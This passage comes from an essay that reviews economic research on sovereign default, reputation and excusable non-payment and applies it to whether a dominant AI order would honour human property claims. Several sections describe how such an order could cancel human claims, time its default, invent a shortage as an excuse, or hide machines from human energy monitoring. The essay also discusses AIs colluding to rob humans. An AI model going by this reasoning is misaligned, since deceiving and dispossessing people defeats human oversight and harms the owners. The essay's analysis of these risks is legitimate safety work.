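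Borrowing governments pay for those returns. A government that owes 40 percent of national income and pays 3 to 4 points more than the safest borrowers spends an extra 1.2 to 1.6 percent of national income every year. Governments that always repay bear this cost too, because it comes from being able to default rather than from defaulting. Meyer and colleagues regard the returns as compensation for risk, comparable to returns on shares, but find them hard to explain by past default losses alone. Earlier studies of shorter periods had found little or no excess return, so the new figures reopen the question of whether lenders charge more than a fair price. The figures are averages over all borrowers, so they don't show that lenders punish defaulters.

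### Why trade falls, and with whom

The reason given in Rose's *One Reason Countries Pay their Debts* (2005) is trade. Rose looked at trade between pairs of countries after a debtor had renegotiated its debts through the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments. According to Panizza and colleagues, trade between the two fell by about 8 percent a year, and the effect lasted for fifteen years. The result may not apply to debts owed to bondholders, who can't put up trade barriers as governments can.

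If creditors were punishing the debtor, its trade with them should fall more than its trade with other countries. According to Tomz and Wright, Martinez and Sandleris (2011) found that default reduced trade most with countries that were not creditors. Another study found that exports to creditor countries rose after a restructuring. These findings are strong evidence against deliberate sanctions as the main cause of the fall in trade after default, but they don't rule out that governments repay because they fear sanctions.

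Trade may fall because companies lose credit. An exporter often has to buy materials and ship its goods weeks before its customer pays, and it borrows to cover the gap. If foreign banks stop lending to everyone in a defaulting country, financially sound companies will lose sales too. Borensztein and Panizza found that default hurt industries that export a lot, but only for three or four years, much less than the fifteen years Rose found. Other research found the largest losses in export industries that depend on outside finance.

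Even this explanation is incomplete. Trade credit shrinks after a default, but when Borensztein and Panizza allowed for that, the link between default and trade was just as strong. Carlos Arteta and Galina Hale also found that foreign credit fell more for companies that didn't export than for exporters, the opposite of what we'd expect if lost credit were the cause. Panizza and colleagues call the connection between default and trade a mystery.

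A fall in trade also overstates the loss to the country, because workers and machines can produce something else. Suppose exports to creditor countries make up 20 percent of national income and fall by 8 percent, a drop equal to 1.6 percent of national income. If the workers and machines that made those exports can produce other goods worth 80 percent as much, the country loses only 0.32 percent of national income a year, or about 5 percent of one year's income over fifteen years. Some companies may gain. One study found that industries competing with imports did relatively well after a default, which is consistent with a fall in trade.

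### Lost output

Federico Sturzenegger found that default was associated with growth about 0.6 percentage points lower, or 2.2 points lower if there was also a banking crisis. Panizza and colleagues estimated that between 1970 and 2006, countries in default grew about 1.3 points a year more slowly than similar countries, after allowing for differences such as investment, education and export prices.

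To separate the effect of default from that of the trouble before it, they first used known warning signs to predict each country's risk of default. They then tested whether unpredicted defaults also slowed growth, since earlier bad news should distort those results less. Growth was about 0.9 percentage points lower for the unpredicted part of default and 1.4 points lower for the predicted part. This suggests that default itself does some harm. But the method works only if the warning signs include everything people knew, and bankers in the defaulting country may have expected a default that the economists did not predict.

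The harm from default seems to come through banks and savers. Panizza and colleagues compare Argentina, which had a currency crisis and defaulted around the end of 2001, with Brazil, which kept paying through its 1999 currency crisis. Much more money left Argentina, but default may not be the only reason, since the countries differed in other ways. Argentina, for instance, had been in recession for years.

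A better test would use events that made default more likely without revealing anything new about the economy. Benjamin Hébert and Jesse Schreger (2017) used New York court rulings in the dispute between Argentina and its holdout creditors. The rulings interpreted a bond contract and gave investors no new information about harvests or tax revenue, so if Argentine shares fell when a ruling made default more likely, the higher risk of default was probably the reason. Hébert and Schreger estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of default reduced the value of Argentine companies by about 6 percent.

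This evidence comes closer than any of the growth comparisons to isolating cause and effect, but it concerns one country and one unusual default, in which the government had the money and a court blocked the payment. Share prices also reflect what investors expect companies to earn, not national output. And a ruling might hurt companies directly, for instance by making foreign banks wary of dealing with anyone in Argentina.

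Output figures also don't show who suffers. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues (2024) have extended the analysis to poverty and mortality, where it is just as hard to separate the effects of default from those of the conditions surrounding it. A drought, for example, can ruin a government's finances and raise the death rate whether or not the government defaults.

For a government deciding whether to pay, how long the damage lasts matters as much as its size. Suppose default cuts growth by 1.3 points a year for three years. Output is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, 2.6 percent in the second and 3.9 percent in the third. If output then returns to its old path, the total loss is 7.8 percent of a year's income, about half of the 16 percent that the government saved in the earlier example. If output never catches up, the country keeps losing 3.9 percent a year, and by the sixth year it has lost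 more than it saved. Borensztein and Panizza found that the effect on growth was short-lived, which favours the smaller figure. But telling a permanent loss from a slow recovery takes many years of data, and other events also affect output during those years.

### Which explanation the figures favour

In the running example, scarce credit, higher interest and lost trade cost the country about 9 in all, while default saves it 16. These figures are rough and depend on the assumptions, but they agree with the simulations in which fear of losing credit supports far less debt than governments owe. This is a large part of why Panizza and colleagues put more weight on costs at home. Bolton and colleagues point out that this leaves the theory incomplete. Modellers now routinely complete it by assuming that default reduces output, but nobody is sure why it does.

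In *(At Least) Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt (2021) studies what predicts default rather than what follows it. The data cover up to 114 developing countries from 1970 to 2015, and the main tests include 141 crises. Eberhardt compared four explanations in one statistical model that also included ordinary economic conditions such as debt payments and foreign reserves.

| Explanation | What Eberhardt measured | Result |
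|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Share of years in default since 1950, and time since the last default | Among the largest effects |
| Punishment | How costly it is for the country to trade | No clear effect |
| Domestic politics | How democratic the government is, and how long its system has lasted | Weak and unstable effects |
| Spillovers from abroad | Defaults or economic conditions in other countries | Among the largest effects |

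The punishment measures were the only ones that could be left out without making the model worse at predicting crises. This need not contradict Panizza and colleagues, who found little support for reputation in credit markets, because the two results are about different things. A government might still worry about its record even if default does little harm on average.

Countries that had spent more of their past in default were less likely to default again, which Eberhardt attributes to the discipline of a bad reputation. The result may instead come from the method, which largely compares each country with itself over time. A country that defaulted once has a clean record before its crisis and a bad one afterwards, so the bad record may appear to have prevented a second crisis that was never likely.

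Eberhardt also defines a crisis broadly. Only about a third of the crises meet a rating agency's definition of default, and the rest are cases in which a government took an unusually large loan from the International Monetary Fund. A government may take such a loan to pay its bondholders. The cost of trading is also a poor measure of how much a government fears lawsuits or seized cargoes. The study is stronger evidence that crises spread between countries than that punishment doesn't matter.

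All these estimates come from countries that defaulted, which are probably the ones that expected default to cost them least or that had no choice. A government whose large banks hold many of its bonds may never default because the damage would be enormous, so it never appears in the data. The average measured cost could therefore be too small to explain why most governments repay, even if they repay because they fear that cost.

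### A debtor with no use for outside credit or trade

None of these economists writes about AI, so applying their figures to a dominant AI order is an inference. If the order financed itself and made everything it needed, losing lenders, paying higher interest and exporting less would not hurt it. The evidence on haircuts would not reassure human creditors either. If the order cancelled every human claim, a haircut of 100 percent, human lenders might stay away for good, but it would not need their loans.

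Lost output could still matter if AIs held the same claims as humans, or if they took the cancellation of human claims as a warning about their own property. Otherwise, the 1.3 percentage points of growth that states lose when they default can't be used to estimate what the order would lose.

Even losses on that scale might not deter the order from cancelling large claims. If honouring human claims cost 5 percent of its output every year, and cancelling them cut growth by 1.3 points for three years, the order would save 5 percent a year and lose at most 3.9. It would gain from the first year even if output never recovered. If the claims cost only 1 percent of output, permanent damage would leave the order worse off every year. If output recovered after three years, it would break even in the eighth year, ignoring discounting. Bondholders are better protected in this respect, because a state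 that defaults saves a fixed sum, while an order that stops paying dividends saves money every year for as long as the shares would have lasted.

The credit figures are more relevant to the years before AI systems become self-sufficient, when they still need human investors to pay for data centers and power stations. A borrower that lost 90 percent of its new funding midway through such a project would be in serious trouble. But in Graf von Luckner and Horn's data, the loss is about 30 percent in the first year after a default and reaches 90 percent only in the fourth. An AI order would therefore avoid most of the loss if it waited to default until it expected to finish building within a year.

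## Does a breach with one group change how others deal with the defaulter?

If a default showed everyone that a government's word was worthless, companies from countries that had lost nothing would become as wary as companies from the countries the government had failed to pay. Foreign direct investment is money that companies put into businesses they control abroad, such as factories and mines. It is a good place to look for this effect because a company that opens a mine may rely on the host government's promises for decades.

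### Which investors pull back

Fuentes and Saravia (2006), in *Sovereign Defaulters*, found that when a country defaulted, only its creditor countries invested less in it. They studied investment between pairs of countries from 1980 to 2003, and counted a country as defaulting when it renegotiated its debts to other governments through the Paris Club. When they treated all investing countries alike, the typical country seemed to invest less in a defaulter, by about 0.05 percent of the defaulter's national income. When they separated creditors from the rest, each creditor country's investment fell by about 0.07 percent of the defaulter's income, as much as the average yearly flow between two countries in their data. On that estimate, a government that defaulted on ten creditor countries would lose investment worth 0.7 percent of a year's income.

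General distrust or a weak economy would put off investors from everywhere, so neither explains this pattern well. Fuentes and Saravia conclude that creditors were punishing the defaulter. They quote a 2006 newspaper article in which diplomats said that companies from their countries could not insure investments in Argentina because it had not paid its debts. Governments often provide such insurance, so an unpaid government can discourage investment by withholding it, even if its companies think no worse of the debtor. Bondholders have no comparable way to keep companies out.

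Some of the findings fit a loss of trust better. Countries with more past defaults attracted less investment, and investment recovered over time. Trade also follows a different pattern, since the fall that Martinez and Sandleris found was not concentrated in trade with creditor countries.

Fuentes and Saravia found no sign that other countries shut out defaulters' investments, although they had little data on investment from poorer countries. This supports Bulow and Rogoff's argument, which depends on the defaulter having somewhere safe to put the money it didn't repay.

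Evidence about treaties is thinner. In 2009 Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel reported that countries belonging to more environmental treaties tended to hold more of one another's assets. They suggested that lenders might be more confident of being repaid by treaty partners because a default could damage the partnership. But they also argued that far-sighted countries are more willing to join costly treaties and would be better borrowers anyway. The link between treaties and lending therefore doesn't show that any country lost a treaty partner by defaulting.

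### Several reputations instead of one

Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that most states have several reputations. They imagine hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and turns out to be hopeless. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you might decide he is untrustworthy and drop your plan to let him look after your house. If you have known him since he was a child and he has always done his work, you conclude only that he can't program.

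On their account, a state breaks an agreement when the burden of keeping it rises above the benefit. Its other partners have reason to worry only if the burden of their agreements would rise similarly and the state values those agreements no more than the one it broke.

Suppose a government gains 10 a year from a treaty with a large neighbour, 2 from a treaty with a small one and 1 from a treaty with a third country. If the cost of keeping each treaty rises to 1.5, the government breaks only the third. At 5, it also breaks the second but keeps its treaty with the large neighbour. At 12, it breaks all three. A breach with the large neighbour is therefore a warning to every partner, but a breach with the third country is a warning only to partners whose treaties are worth as little to the government. Downs and Jones find it disconcerting that reputation gives the most protection to the partners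 who least need it.

Downs and Jones take their examples from diplomacy. The United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations while it paid its bills to NATO, and officials at each organisation planned around its record with their own organisation. NATO countries worked together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while Americans and Europeans quarrelled over bananas. These examples are illustrations rather than a systematic test. But Downs and Jones also report that the literature contains virtually no examples of a state that broke an agreement in one area and lost its reputation in every other.

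They distinguish distrust from punishment by looking at where partners cut back. A partner that expects another breach cuts back where that breach would hurt it most, while a partner that wants to punish cuts back where doing so will hurt the offender most. The United States periodically threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization over human rights, but didn't threaten to keep China out of environmental or arms agreements. Withdrawing investment insurance from Argentina could be either distrust or punishment, since an unpaid government might want to avoid a second loss. But governments that had lost nothing could also have learned to distrust Argentina, and investment from their countries didn't fall, so punishment seems more likely.

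New states are an exception, because partners have little else to judge them by. Early AI systems with property of their own might be in the same position, and one broken promise to humans would then count heavily against them. It would count for less as they built separate records with humans and with other AIs, which could happen quickly for systems that made thousands of deals a day.

A breach may also change how others treat the defaulter if it frightens them. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that a state that violates its security commitments signals "a threatening lack of restraint". Other states may then treat it as dangerous, whatever they think of its reliability as a treaty partner. A missed bond payment is unlikely to have that effect. An AI that seized human property by force might alarm other AIs even if it had kept every promise to them.

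### Creditors who get paid while others don't

A government in financial trouble can choose whom to pay. In *The Seniority Structure of Sovereign Debt*, Schlegl, Trebesch and Wright (2019) used data on missed payments and haircuts to work out the order in which governments pay their creditors. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank are usually paid first. Private lenders, such as banks and bondholders, typically come next. Other governments that have lent to the one in trouble tend to be paid later and lose more.

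Debtors usually give bondholders priority over creditor governments. This is surprising if sovereigns pay whoever can hurt them most, because governments control navies, tariffs and investment insurance. Perhaps debtors expect other governments to hold back for political reasons, or think they will need new private loans sooner than new government loans.

A bank that knows which creditors governments usually pay first has little reason to panic when a government misses a payment to another government. It should worry much more if the government stops paying the IMF, because a debtor that defaults on its most favoured creditor may soon default on the rest. Downs and Jones apply the same reasoning to treaties. This reasoning also helps explain why most defaulters in Graf von Luckner and Horn's data could borrow again before settling with their old creditors.

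Governments also seem to treat domestic and foreign creditors differently, since Reinhart and Rogoff found far fewer open defaults on domestic debt than on external debt. In 2012, Greece treated bonds differently according to their governing law, and spared holdouts whose bonds were under foreign law.

A debtor can't always choose to pay some creditors and not others. A New York court stopped Argentina from paying its new bondholders unless it also paid the holdouts. An attempt to treat human and AI claimants differently might fail in the same way if the systems that process dividends would not pay one group without the other. But a dominant AI order would probably control those systems.

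Creditors can also see in advance which group they belong to. A bank that expects to be near the back of the queue can charge more or refuse to lend. Lenders' calm about selective default may therefore depend on a repayment order that changes slowly and that they can account for before lending.

### The farmer and the hen

Assadi's case for AI property rights depends on AIs seeing a theft from humans as a warning to themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say an AI that watched another AI take humans' property would not think it a thief, just as you would not think a man a thief if you saw him "take eggs from a hen in his barn". An AI could consistently respect what other AIs own and ignore what humans own. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to strongly prefer that arrangement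 to one in which slow, stupid primates supposedly controlled almost everything on Earth.

They also think AIs might check one another's honesty in ways that humans can't. AIs might inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others could easily see they were trustworthy, or supervise the building of a new AI that they all trusted to represent them.

The hen example assumes much of what it is supposed to show. The man takes eggs in his own barn from a hen that is presumably his, and the law has never treated hens as owners. If he took the eggs from a neighbour's barn, anyone watching would call him a thief. Humans, unlike the hen, would start out as registered owners, under rules that AIs had used themselves. An AI that saw those registrations cancelled would learn that registrations can be cancelled, whatever it thought of humans.

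Yudkowsky and Soares have another example that partly answers this. They imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. They predict that people would end up with almost all the power despite the mice's legal titles, though nobody could say when or under what form of government. The people of that city would have no reason to fear being treated like the mice. But an AI that expected a better model to replace it might well conclude that it would be treated as humans had been.

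In the AXRP interview, Filan argues that if this fear were strong enough, people who expected AIs to overtake them would stop eating pigs to set a better example. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anyone else's life, so humans who kill them aren't breaking a rule that both sides keep. Assadi adds that most people have never thought about how future AIs might treat them, whereas AIs would know that later AIs were coming. Filan points out that people who work on AI risk have thought about it, and most of them still aren't vegetarian. This is weak evidence, since no single person's diet will affect what AIs do. But each AI in a large society might likewise think that its own small part in a theft would make no difference to how later AIs behave.

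American history is a harder case for Assadi. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to take up modern farming, which needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and give up the rest in a partly forced sale. The Cherokees in Georgia adopted modern farming and a system of government like the American one. Settlers moved onto their land anyway, and under Andrew Jackson the United States stopped honouring its agreements. Assadi argues that this was irrational, because it gave tribes further west good reason to fight rather than negotiate.

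Downs and Jones would expect those tribes to take the warning, since the United States valued its agreements with them no more highly than those with the Cherokees. White landowners could see the same events and continue to buy and sell land with confidence, because they knew that the government had drawn the line by race and would never treat them the same way.

### When a line around humans would hold

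Humans are safer if AIs cannot single them out for robbery without each AI fearing that it will be singled out later. Whether an AI has that fear depends largely on which rule it thinks the robbers are following. The rule might be that only AIs can own property, or that the strong may rob anyone who is no longer useful. If humans are the only group that is no longer useful, both rules have the same victims at first. But an AI that expects to become obsolete would be safe under the first rule and in danger under the second.

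Suppose humans own 5 percent of all wealth. An AI then gains by joining in the theft only if doing so adds less than a 5 percent chance that it later loses everything. If it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of becoming obsolete, it should refuse if it sees more than a 10 percent chance that the rule is really about usefulness. If it thinks it has only a 10 percent chance of becoming obsolete, it should refuse only if it sees more than a 50 percent chance that the rule is about usefulness.

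The thief could try to influence this guess. Morse and Pratt (2019) describe how states accused of breaking international rules deny the charge or call the violation an accident, then play down its seriousness or promise to obey the rules in future. An AI order could similarly announce that its seizure concerned only humans and would never be repeated, but AIs that stood to lose everything would want better evidence than an announcement.

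A theft might also upset the balance of power between AIs, even if it set no precedent. Suppose power is proportional to wealth, the stronger side always wins and loses nothing in a fight, and the winners divide what they take in proportion to what they already have. The table shows two worlds with three AIs in each.

| Strongest AI | Middle AI | Weakest AI | Humans | Strongest AI's share after all three rob humans |
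|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 25% | 5% | 42.1% |
| 48% | 27% | 20% | 5% | 50.5% |

In the first world, robbing the humans does not lead the AIs to rob each other. No AI can overpower the other two after the theft. Two of them could rob the third, but the larger of the two would then own more than half of everything and could rob its partner, so the smaller one refuses. In the second world, the strongest AI could rob both of the others after the theft. Those two do better to defend the humans, and together with the humans they own 52 percent of everything and can win.

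This protection works only within a narrow range. If humans own 5 percent of all wealth, the strongest AI must own between 47.5 and 50 percent. If humans own 1 percent, it must own between 49.5 and 50 percent. Most of the time, then, humans would have to rely on AIs fearing the precedent.

A clear difference between humans and AIs would make the line easier to trust. The difference is obvious today, but it would be less obvious if some humans existed as digital copies of their brains, which Filan would still count as human. They would run on computers, as AIs do, and might be able to receive similar upgrades. If AIs then robbed biological humans and spared the digital ones, observers might conclude that the line was about ability. The line would also be harder to trust if human and AI abilities overlapped, because an AI only slightly more capable than humans could easily imagine the line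 moving up to include it.

Mixed ownership makes theft from humans more expensive for AIs. If AIs had lent money to humans and accepted their shares as security, a regime that cancelled those shares would leave the lenders with bad debts. It could compensate them, but every AI whose claims depended on human assets would have to trust it to do so. Humans who kept their wealth in separate funds and dealt only with one another would be easier to rob.

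Mutual inspection would help AIs to separate a breach with humans from a breach with one another, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, because each could check that the others meant to rob only humans. Assadi similarly says in the interview that before starting a business with someone, it would be useful to simulate that person in a thousand situations and look for fraud. But an AI has to be capable enough to understand the mind it is inspecting. An older model might understand a much newer one no better than humans could, and it would then have the same reason as humans to distrust the newer model's promises. An enforcer built jointly in advance could solve this problem, provided that later, more capable AIs could not replace it.

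Experiments could settle part of this dispute. Researchers could give AI agents their own budgets, let them trade on credit, and show some of them another agent cheating a human. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the observers would keep offering the cheat the same terms. If Downs and Jones's reasoning carries over to AIs, the only observers to demand payment in advance would be those the cheat values as little as it values the human. If Assadi is right, agents that expect a better model to replace them would also become more cautious, even if they are valuable partners now.

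The researchers would have to separate the effects of self-interest from those of training, since a model trained to care about humans might refuse to deal with the cheat for that reason alone. They could repeat the experiment with a weaker AI as the victim, and vary whether the observers expect to become obsolete. They could also test whether older models can predict from a newer model's internal workings when it will cheat them. If they can't, a pact based on mutual inspection would exclude older AIs as well as humans, and the older AIs would have a reason to oppose it.

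## Which defaults are forgiven, and who judges the excuse

Lenders may forgive some missed payments. A government that stops paying after an earthquake breaks its contract just as much as one that stops paying during a boom, but lenders have less reason to distrust it afterwards. Grossman and Van Huyck (1985), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, argue that lenders expect to receive less in bad times and charge for this in advance. They call non-payment in those circumstances excusable default. In a strategic default, the debtor could pay but chooses not to.

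### A loan that includes insurance

Grossman and Van Huyck begin by noting that sovereigns tend to default when things are going badly, usually still pay something, and can often borrow again soon. This pattern makes sense if a loan is partly an insurance policy that pays out in advance. The lender hands over the money at the start, and the government keeps more of it if disaster strikes, whereas it might struggle to collect from an ordinary insurer, which pays only after the disaster.

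Suppose both sides understand that a government will repay 100 after a good year and 40 after a bad one, and that one year in five is bad. On average it will repay 88. If lenders want a 5 percent return and don't mind risk, they advance 88/1.05, or about 83.8. In a good year the government pays an effective interest rate of 19 percent, which includes the price of insurance against a bad year. In a bad year the lenders lose more than half their money, but they have no reason to feel cheated.

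The government is most tempted to cheat in a good year, when it owes the full 100. As in Eaton and Gersovitz's model, it pays because otherwise it could never borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff's objection about saving would apply here too, but Grossman and Van Huyck assume savings can never smooth out all the bad years.

Lenders also have to know which kind of year it is. If they can't check, the government can claim a bad year every time and pay only 40. Lenders who expect this will lend only 40/1.05, or about 38.1. Even an honest government loses more than half its credit, because it can't prove it is honest.

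Lenders could instead ration excuses, for example by accepting four excuses every twenty years without asking for proof. The government would then have a reason to save them for the years it most needed them. But an unlucky government could run out, and lenders would have to know roughly how often bad years come to set the limit.

### Whether defaults come in bad times

If most defaults were excusable, they should come in bad years. In *Do Countries Default in "Bad Times"?* (2007), Tomz and Wright found only a weak tendency of this kind, as they did in their later survey. Chile defaulted in 1880, when its output was more than 10 percent above trend, but kept paying in 1921, when output was more than 20 percent below. Among countries with output more than 7 percent below trend, 4.3 percent began a default that year, compared with 2.3 percent of countries more than 7 percent above trend. Tomz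 and Wright conclude that history contains both excusable and opportunistic defaults.

The link looks much stronger with a different estimate of the trend. A common method fits a smooth curve to a country's output in every year, including the years after the default. A long slump pulls the curve down, so output at its start can look normal. One version of this method puts Argentina slightly above trend in 2001, a year when its economy shrank by 5 percent.

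Panizza (2025), in *Do countries default in bad times?*, compares output with a forecast based only on earlier years. Of 79 defaults between 1975 and 2020, 19 percent came in good times by this measure, and output was on average 6.9 percent below the forecast. Under three other ways of estimating the trend, between 35 and 54 percent of the same defaults came in good times.

Panizza's measure is closer to what lenders could have known at the time, so it is probably the better test of whether they had grounds to forgive. But if economists with decades of records disagree this much about which years were bad, lenders in the middle of a crisis would find it even harder to tell. A bad year also doesn't prove that a government couldn't pay. The clearest strategic default in Panizza's data is Ecuador's in 2008, when the economy was growing by more than 6 percent and President Rafael Correa had promised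 voters not to pay the foreign debt.

### Negotiated and confrontational defaults

Governments in debt trouble also differ in how they treat their creditors. Trebesch and Zabel (2016), in *The Output Costs of Hard and Soft Sovereign Default*, use an index that scores this treatment from 1 to 10 for each year of a crisis. A government scores higher if it suspends payments without consulting its creditors, refuses to negotiate or threatens repudiation. It also scores higher if it withholds information about its debts or gets into a dispute over inaccurate figures, as Brazil did in 1987.

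Trebesch and Zabel split 31 crises since 1980 into a milder and a more confrontational half. Output fell only slightly in the milder half, but in the confrontational half it fell by around 7 percent in the first year and was still more than 5 percent below its earlier level five years after the default began.

We would expect this if people forgave governments that had good excuses and negotiated honestly. But Trebesch and Zabel did not test whether the confrontational governments had worse excuses, and they do not claim that confrontation caused the losses. A government might stop paying without warning because its economy is collapsing and it has no money left.

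### What Philip II's bankers were willing to forgive

The loan contracts of Philip II of Spain show which excuses his bankers accepted in advance. In *Risk Sharing with the Monarch*, Drelichman and Voth (2013) transcribed 434 of his short-term loans from nearly 5,000 handwritten pages. Of the 393 they analysed, 270 had at least one clause that changed the terms if a particular event occurred.

Taxes on silver from the Americas brought in up to 40 percent of the king's revenue in good years and very little in bad ones. Many contracts therefore let him pay late if the silver fleet failed to arrive or a particular tax fell short. Others let him postpone a payment just because he wanted to. The table shows what happened on average when he used each kind of clause.

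| Reason for paying late | Extra time | Change in the bankers' yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| The silver fleet was late or too small | 2.6 months | +0.4 percentage points |
| A tax brought in too little | 4.6 months | −1.7 points |
| The king chose to delay | 1.6 months | +4.1 points |

When a tax fell short, the bankers waited longer and earned less, so they shared the king's losses. They charged him heavily when he delayed by choice. Contracts that gave him that choice also cost 4.3 points more, whether or not he used it.

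A 1591 loan from the Genoese banker Tomas Fiesco excused the king for missing a payment only if the silver fleet failed to arrive. The king was due to pay 90,100 ducats from the fleet's silver that November. If he paid on time, Fiesco would earn 23.2 percent a year. If the fleet didn't come and the king paid late, Fiesco would earn 24.0 percent. If the fleet came and the king didn't pay, Fiesco could keep about 50,000 ducats that he had not yet handed over and still collect everything he was owed, for a return of 39.8 percent.

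The bankers could check that excuse easily. News of the silver crossed the Atlantic on the same ships as the silver, so the king didn't hear it first. Commercial newsletters across Europe reported the size of each cargo. Cities and private contractors collected most of the taxes and had their own reasons to collect as much as they could.

No clause in Philip's loans covered a war that went badly. In September 1575, with the Dutch revolt escalating and revenue low, he suspended payments on 14.6 million ducats of loans. Under the settlement two years later, bankers without collateral lost more than half of what he owed them. Yet the same bankers later lent to him again, at about the same rates and in loans of about the same average size. Drelichman and Voth infer that the bankers had always understood that he might not pay in such a crisis.

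The evidence is good but leaves room for doubt. Philip borrowed little from 1578 to 1582, so his bankers had time to see his finances recover before they lent heavily again. They could see that he was at war, but not whether he needed to be. Drelichman and Voth argue that abandoning the Low Countries would have endangered his other territories. A lender who accepts that argument is trusting the debtor to judge which of its expenses are necessary.

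The bankers did change one kind of protection in their contracts. Before 1575, more than half of the special clauses let them sell collateral if the king missed the last payment, but the Crown stopped them from selling it during the default. Later contracts more often let them swap their claims for safer long-term bonds whenever they wished, even if he had not missed a payment.

### Excuses written into modern bonds

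State-contingent debt is debt whose payments depend on specified events. Governments rarely issue it in normal times, and most bonds linked to national output have followed a default. Strohecker and George trace such instruments to the Brady bonds that Latin American countries issued after the debt crisis of the 1980s. Argentina used state-contingent debt in 2005 and Greece did in 2012, and the magazine International Finance gives Ukraine, Sri Lanka and Zambia as recent examples. In 2026 Suriname's debt settlement was attracting attention as a model for other poor countries. *Suriname Bet Its Bondholders on Oil It Has Not Pumped Yet* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the settlement includes a bond tied to oil that the country will not pump until 2028.

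The IMF's *Sovereign Debt Trends and Challenges* describes these bonds as a way to bridge the gap between the IMF's economic forecasts and those of creditors. Creditors who are more optimistic than the IMF can accept low fixed payments in return for extra money if growth is strong. But the terms can be hard to value, and an investor at the asset manager Amundi complained to Strohecker and George that they were very complicated.

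Caribbean governments have led in using a simpler version, the disaster pause clause. It suspends payments for an agreed period after an event such as an earthquake or hurricane passes a set threshold. *Innovations in Sovereign Debt* (2023) explains that the postponed payments can carry enough interest to leave the lender no worse off. In April 2023, only Grenada, Barbados, the Bahamas and two public lenders had such clauses or planned to offer them soon. The debt-relief project DRGR (2025) considers the clauses useful but says they have high transaction costs.

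A lender can check a storm's wind speed or the arrival of a silver fleet without trusting the debtor, but the debtor government usually compiles the figures for national output. According to the IMF's *A Stocktaking of the Current International Architecture for Resolving Sovereign Debt* (2025), creditors in recent restructurings have pushed for contracts that oblige governments to provide information. IMF staff see some benefit in this but warn that it takes up governments' limited resources. Some new bonds also contain loss reinstatement clauses, which make a second restructuring more expensive for the government by protecting creditors who took a loss in the first.

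### What an AI order might plead

None of these sources discusses AI, but their reasoning suggests that a human claim that shrinks in bad years might survive a crisis in which a dominant AI order would cancel a fixed one. Suppose that one year in five is bad, that resources are worth twice as much to the order in bad years, and that missing a payment would cost it the equivalent of 80. It would pay a fixed 60 in good years but default in bad ones, when paying would cost it the equivalent of 120. If it instead owed 70 in good years and 20 in bad ones, the average payment due would still be 60, but the order would always pay because paying would never cost it more than the equivalent of 70.

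This advantage depends on resources being worth more to the order in bad years. Suppose instead that they are always worth the same to it, and that it would lose 65 by missing a payment. It would pay a fixed 60 every year but refuse to pay 70 in the first good year. An AI order with large reserves and no urgent needs might be this kind of debtor.

Humans would also have to judge its excuses, which might be as hard as judging its promises. The order could say that it needed all its output to repair failing data centers or defend itself against a rival AI, and humans might not understand its economy well enough to disagree. It could also make the excuse true by spending everything on expansion, much as Philip spent his revenue on wars. Grossman and Van Huyck leave this kind of behaviour out of their model and admit that the omission is a problem.

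If humans can't check any excuse, their claim is worth only its guaranteed minimum. In the loan example, raising the bad-year payment from 40 to 60 and lowering the good-year payment from 100 to 95 keeps the average payment at 88. But if the debtor always pleads a bad year, the change raises the claim's value from 38.1 to 57.1. Humans who doubted their ability to check excuses would do well to bargain for a high minimum, even though the order would find it harder to pay in a real crisis.

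Humans could still check some events with their own instruments. Natural disasters are the easiest to check, but they might provide little evidence of what the order could afford. Some disasters have cost small Caribbean states more than a year's output, while a hurricane might barely affect an order with data centers on every continent.

Energy use would be a better guide. Almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, and human-run satellites could look for that heat. A claim to a fixed share of the order's energy would fall automatically when the order really had less. But the order might hide some of its machines underground or far out in space. More efficient chips could also make the order much richer without increasing its energy use, and humans paid in energy would get none of the gain.

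Another possibility is to let the order cut payments to humans only if it cut payments to AI shareholders by the same proportion. Humans would then not have to work out what the order could afford. The AI shareholders would be able to examine its excuse and would have a reason to, like the private contractors who collected Philip's taxes. But the order could secretly compensate the shareholders.

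The order might also have the right to postpone any payment without an excuse if it paid a high interest rate. If it could earn 10 percent on its investments and had to pay 15 percent on postponed payments, it would postpone only when it was short of resources. If it could earn 50 percent, it would postpone every year. Fiesco could also protect himself by keeping money he had not yet lent, whereas a retired shareholder has nothing to hold back. Rationing excuses would also be difficult, because humans would have little idea how often an AI economy has bad years.

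Catching the order in a lie would help humans only if someone then treated the order differently. If it no longer needed human lenders, that someone would have to be other AIs, which would probably judge its excuses better than humans would. Openly seizing human property might alarm them, but a believable story about a shortage might not. An order that wanted to stop paying humans would therefore have a reason to invent a shortage, and humans would depend on other AIs to recognize the lie and care about it.

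## How rulers treated creditors who had no power over them

Kings and governments have sometimes owed money or land to people who could do little to make them pay. Most of these creditors had some leverage at first, but several lost it over a few decades. Their histories show how a debtor behaves as its creditors become weaker.

### Lenders to medieval kings

Veitch (1986), in *Repudiations and Confiscations by the Medieval State*, treats a bargain between a king and his lenders as a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps only while it gains more by continuing than by stopping. The victim of a breach can only end the relationship. North and Weingast (1989) report in *Constitutions and Commitment* that Veitch found that medieval states mostly honoured their debts, but that several major repudiations came after a second, usually more plentiful source of money had appeared.

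The Jews of England were probably the weakest of these lenders. They numbered perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 in the mid-thirteenth century, in a country of about 4 million. The Church forbade Christians to charge interest, so Jews did most of the open moneylending, mainly to the king's subjects rather than to the king. By law, everything they owned belonged to the king. Barons could hold him to a promise because they had armed followers (Koyama 2010, *The political economy of expulsion*), but Jewish lenders had only the king's protection.

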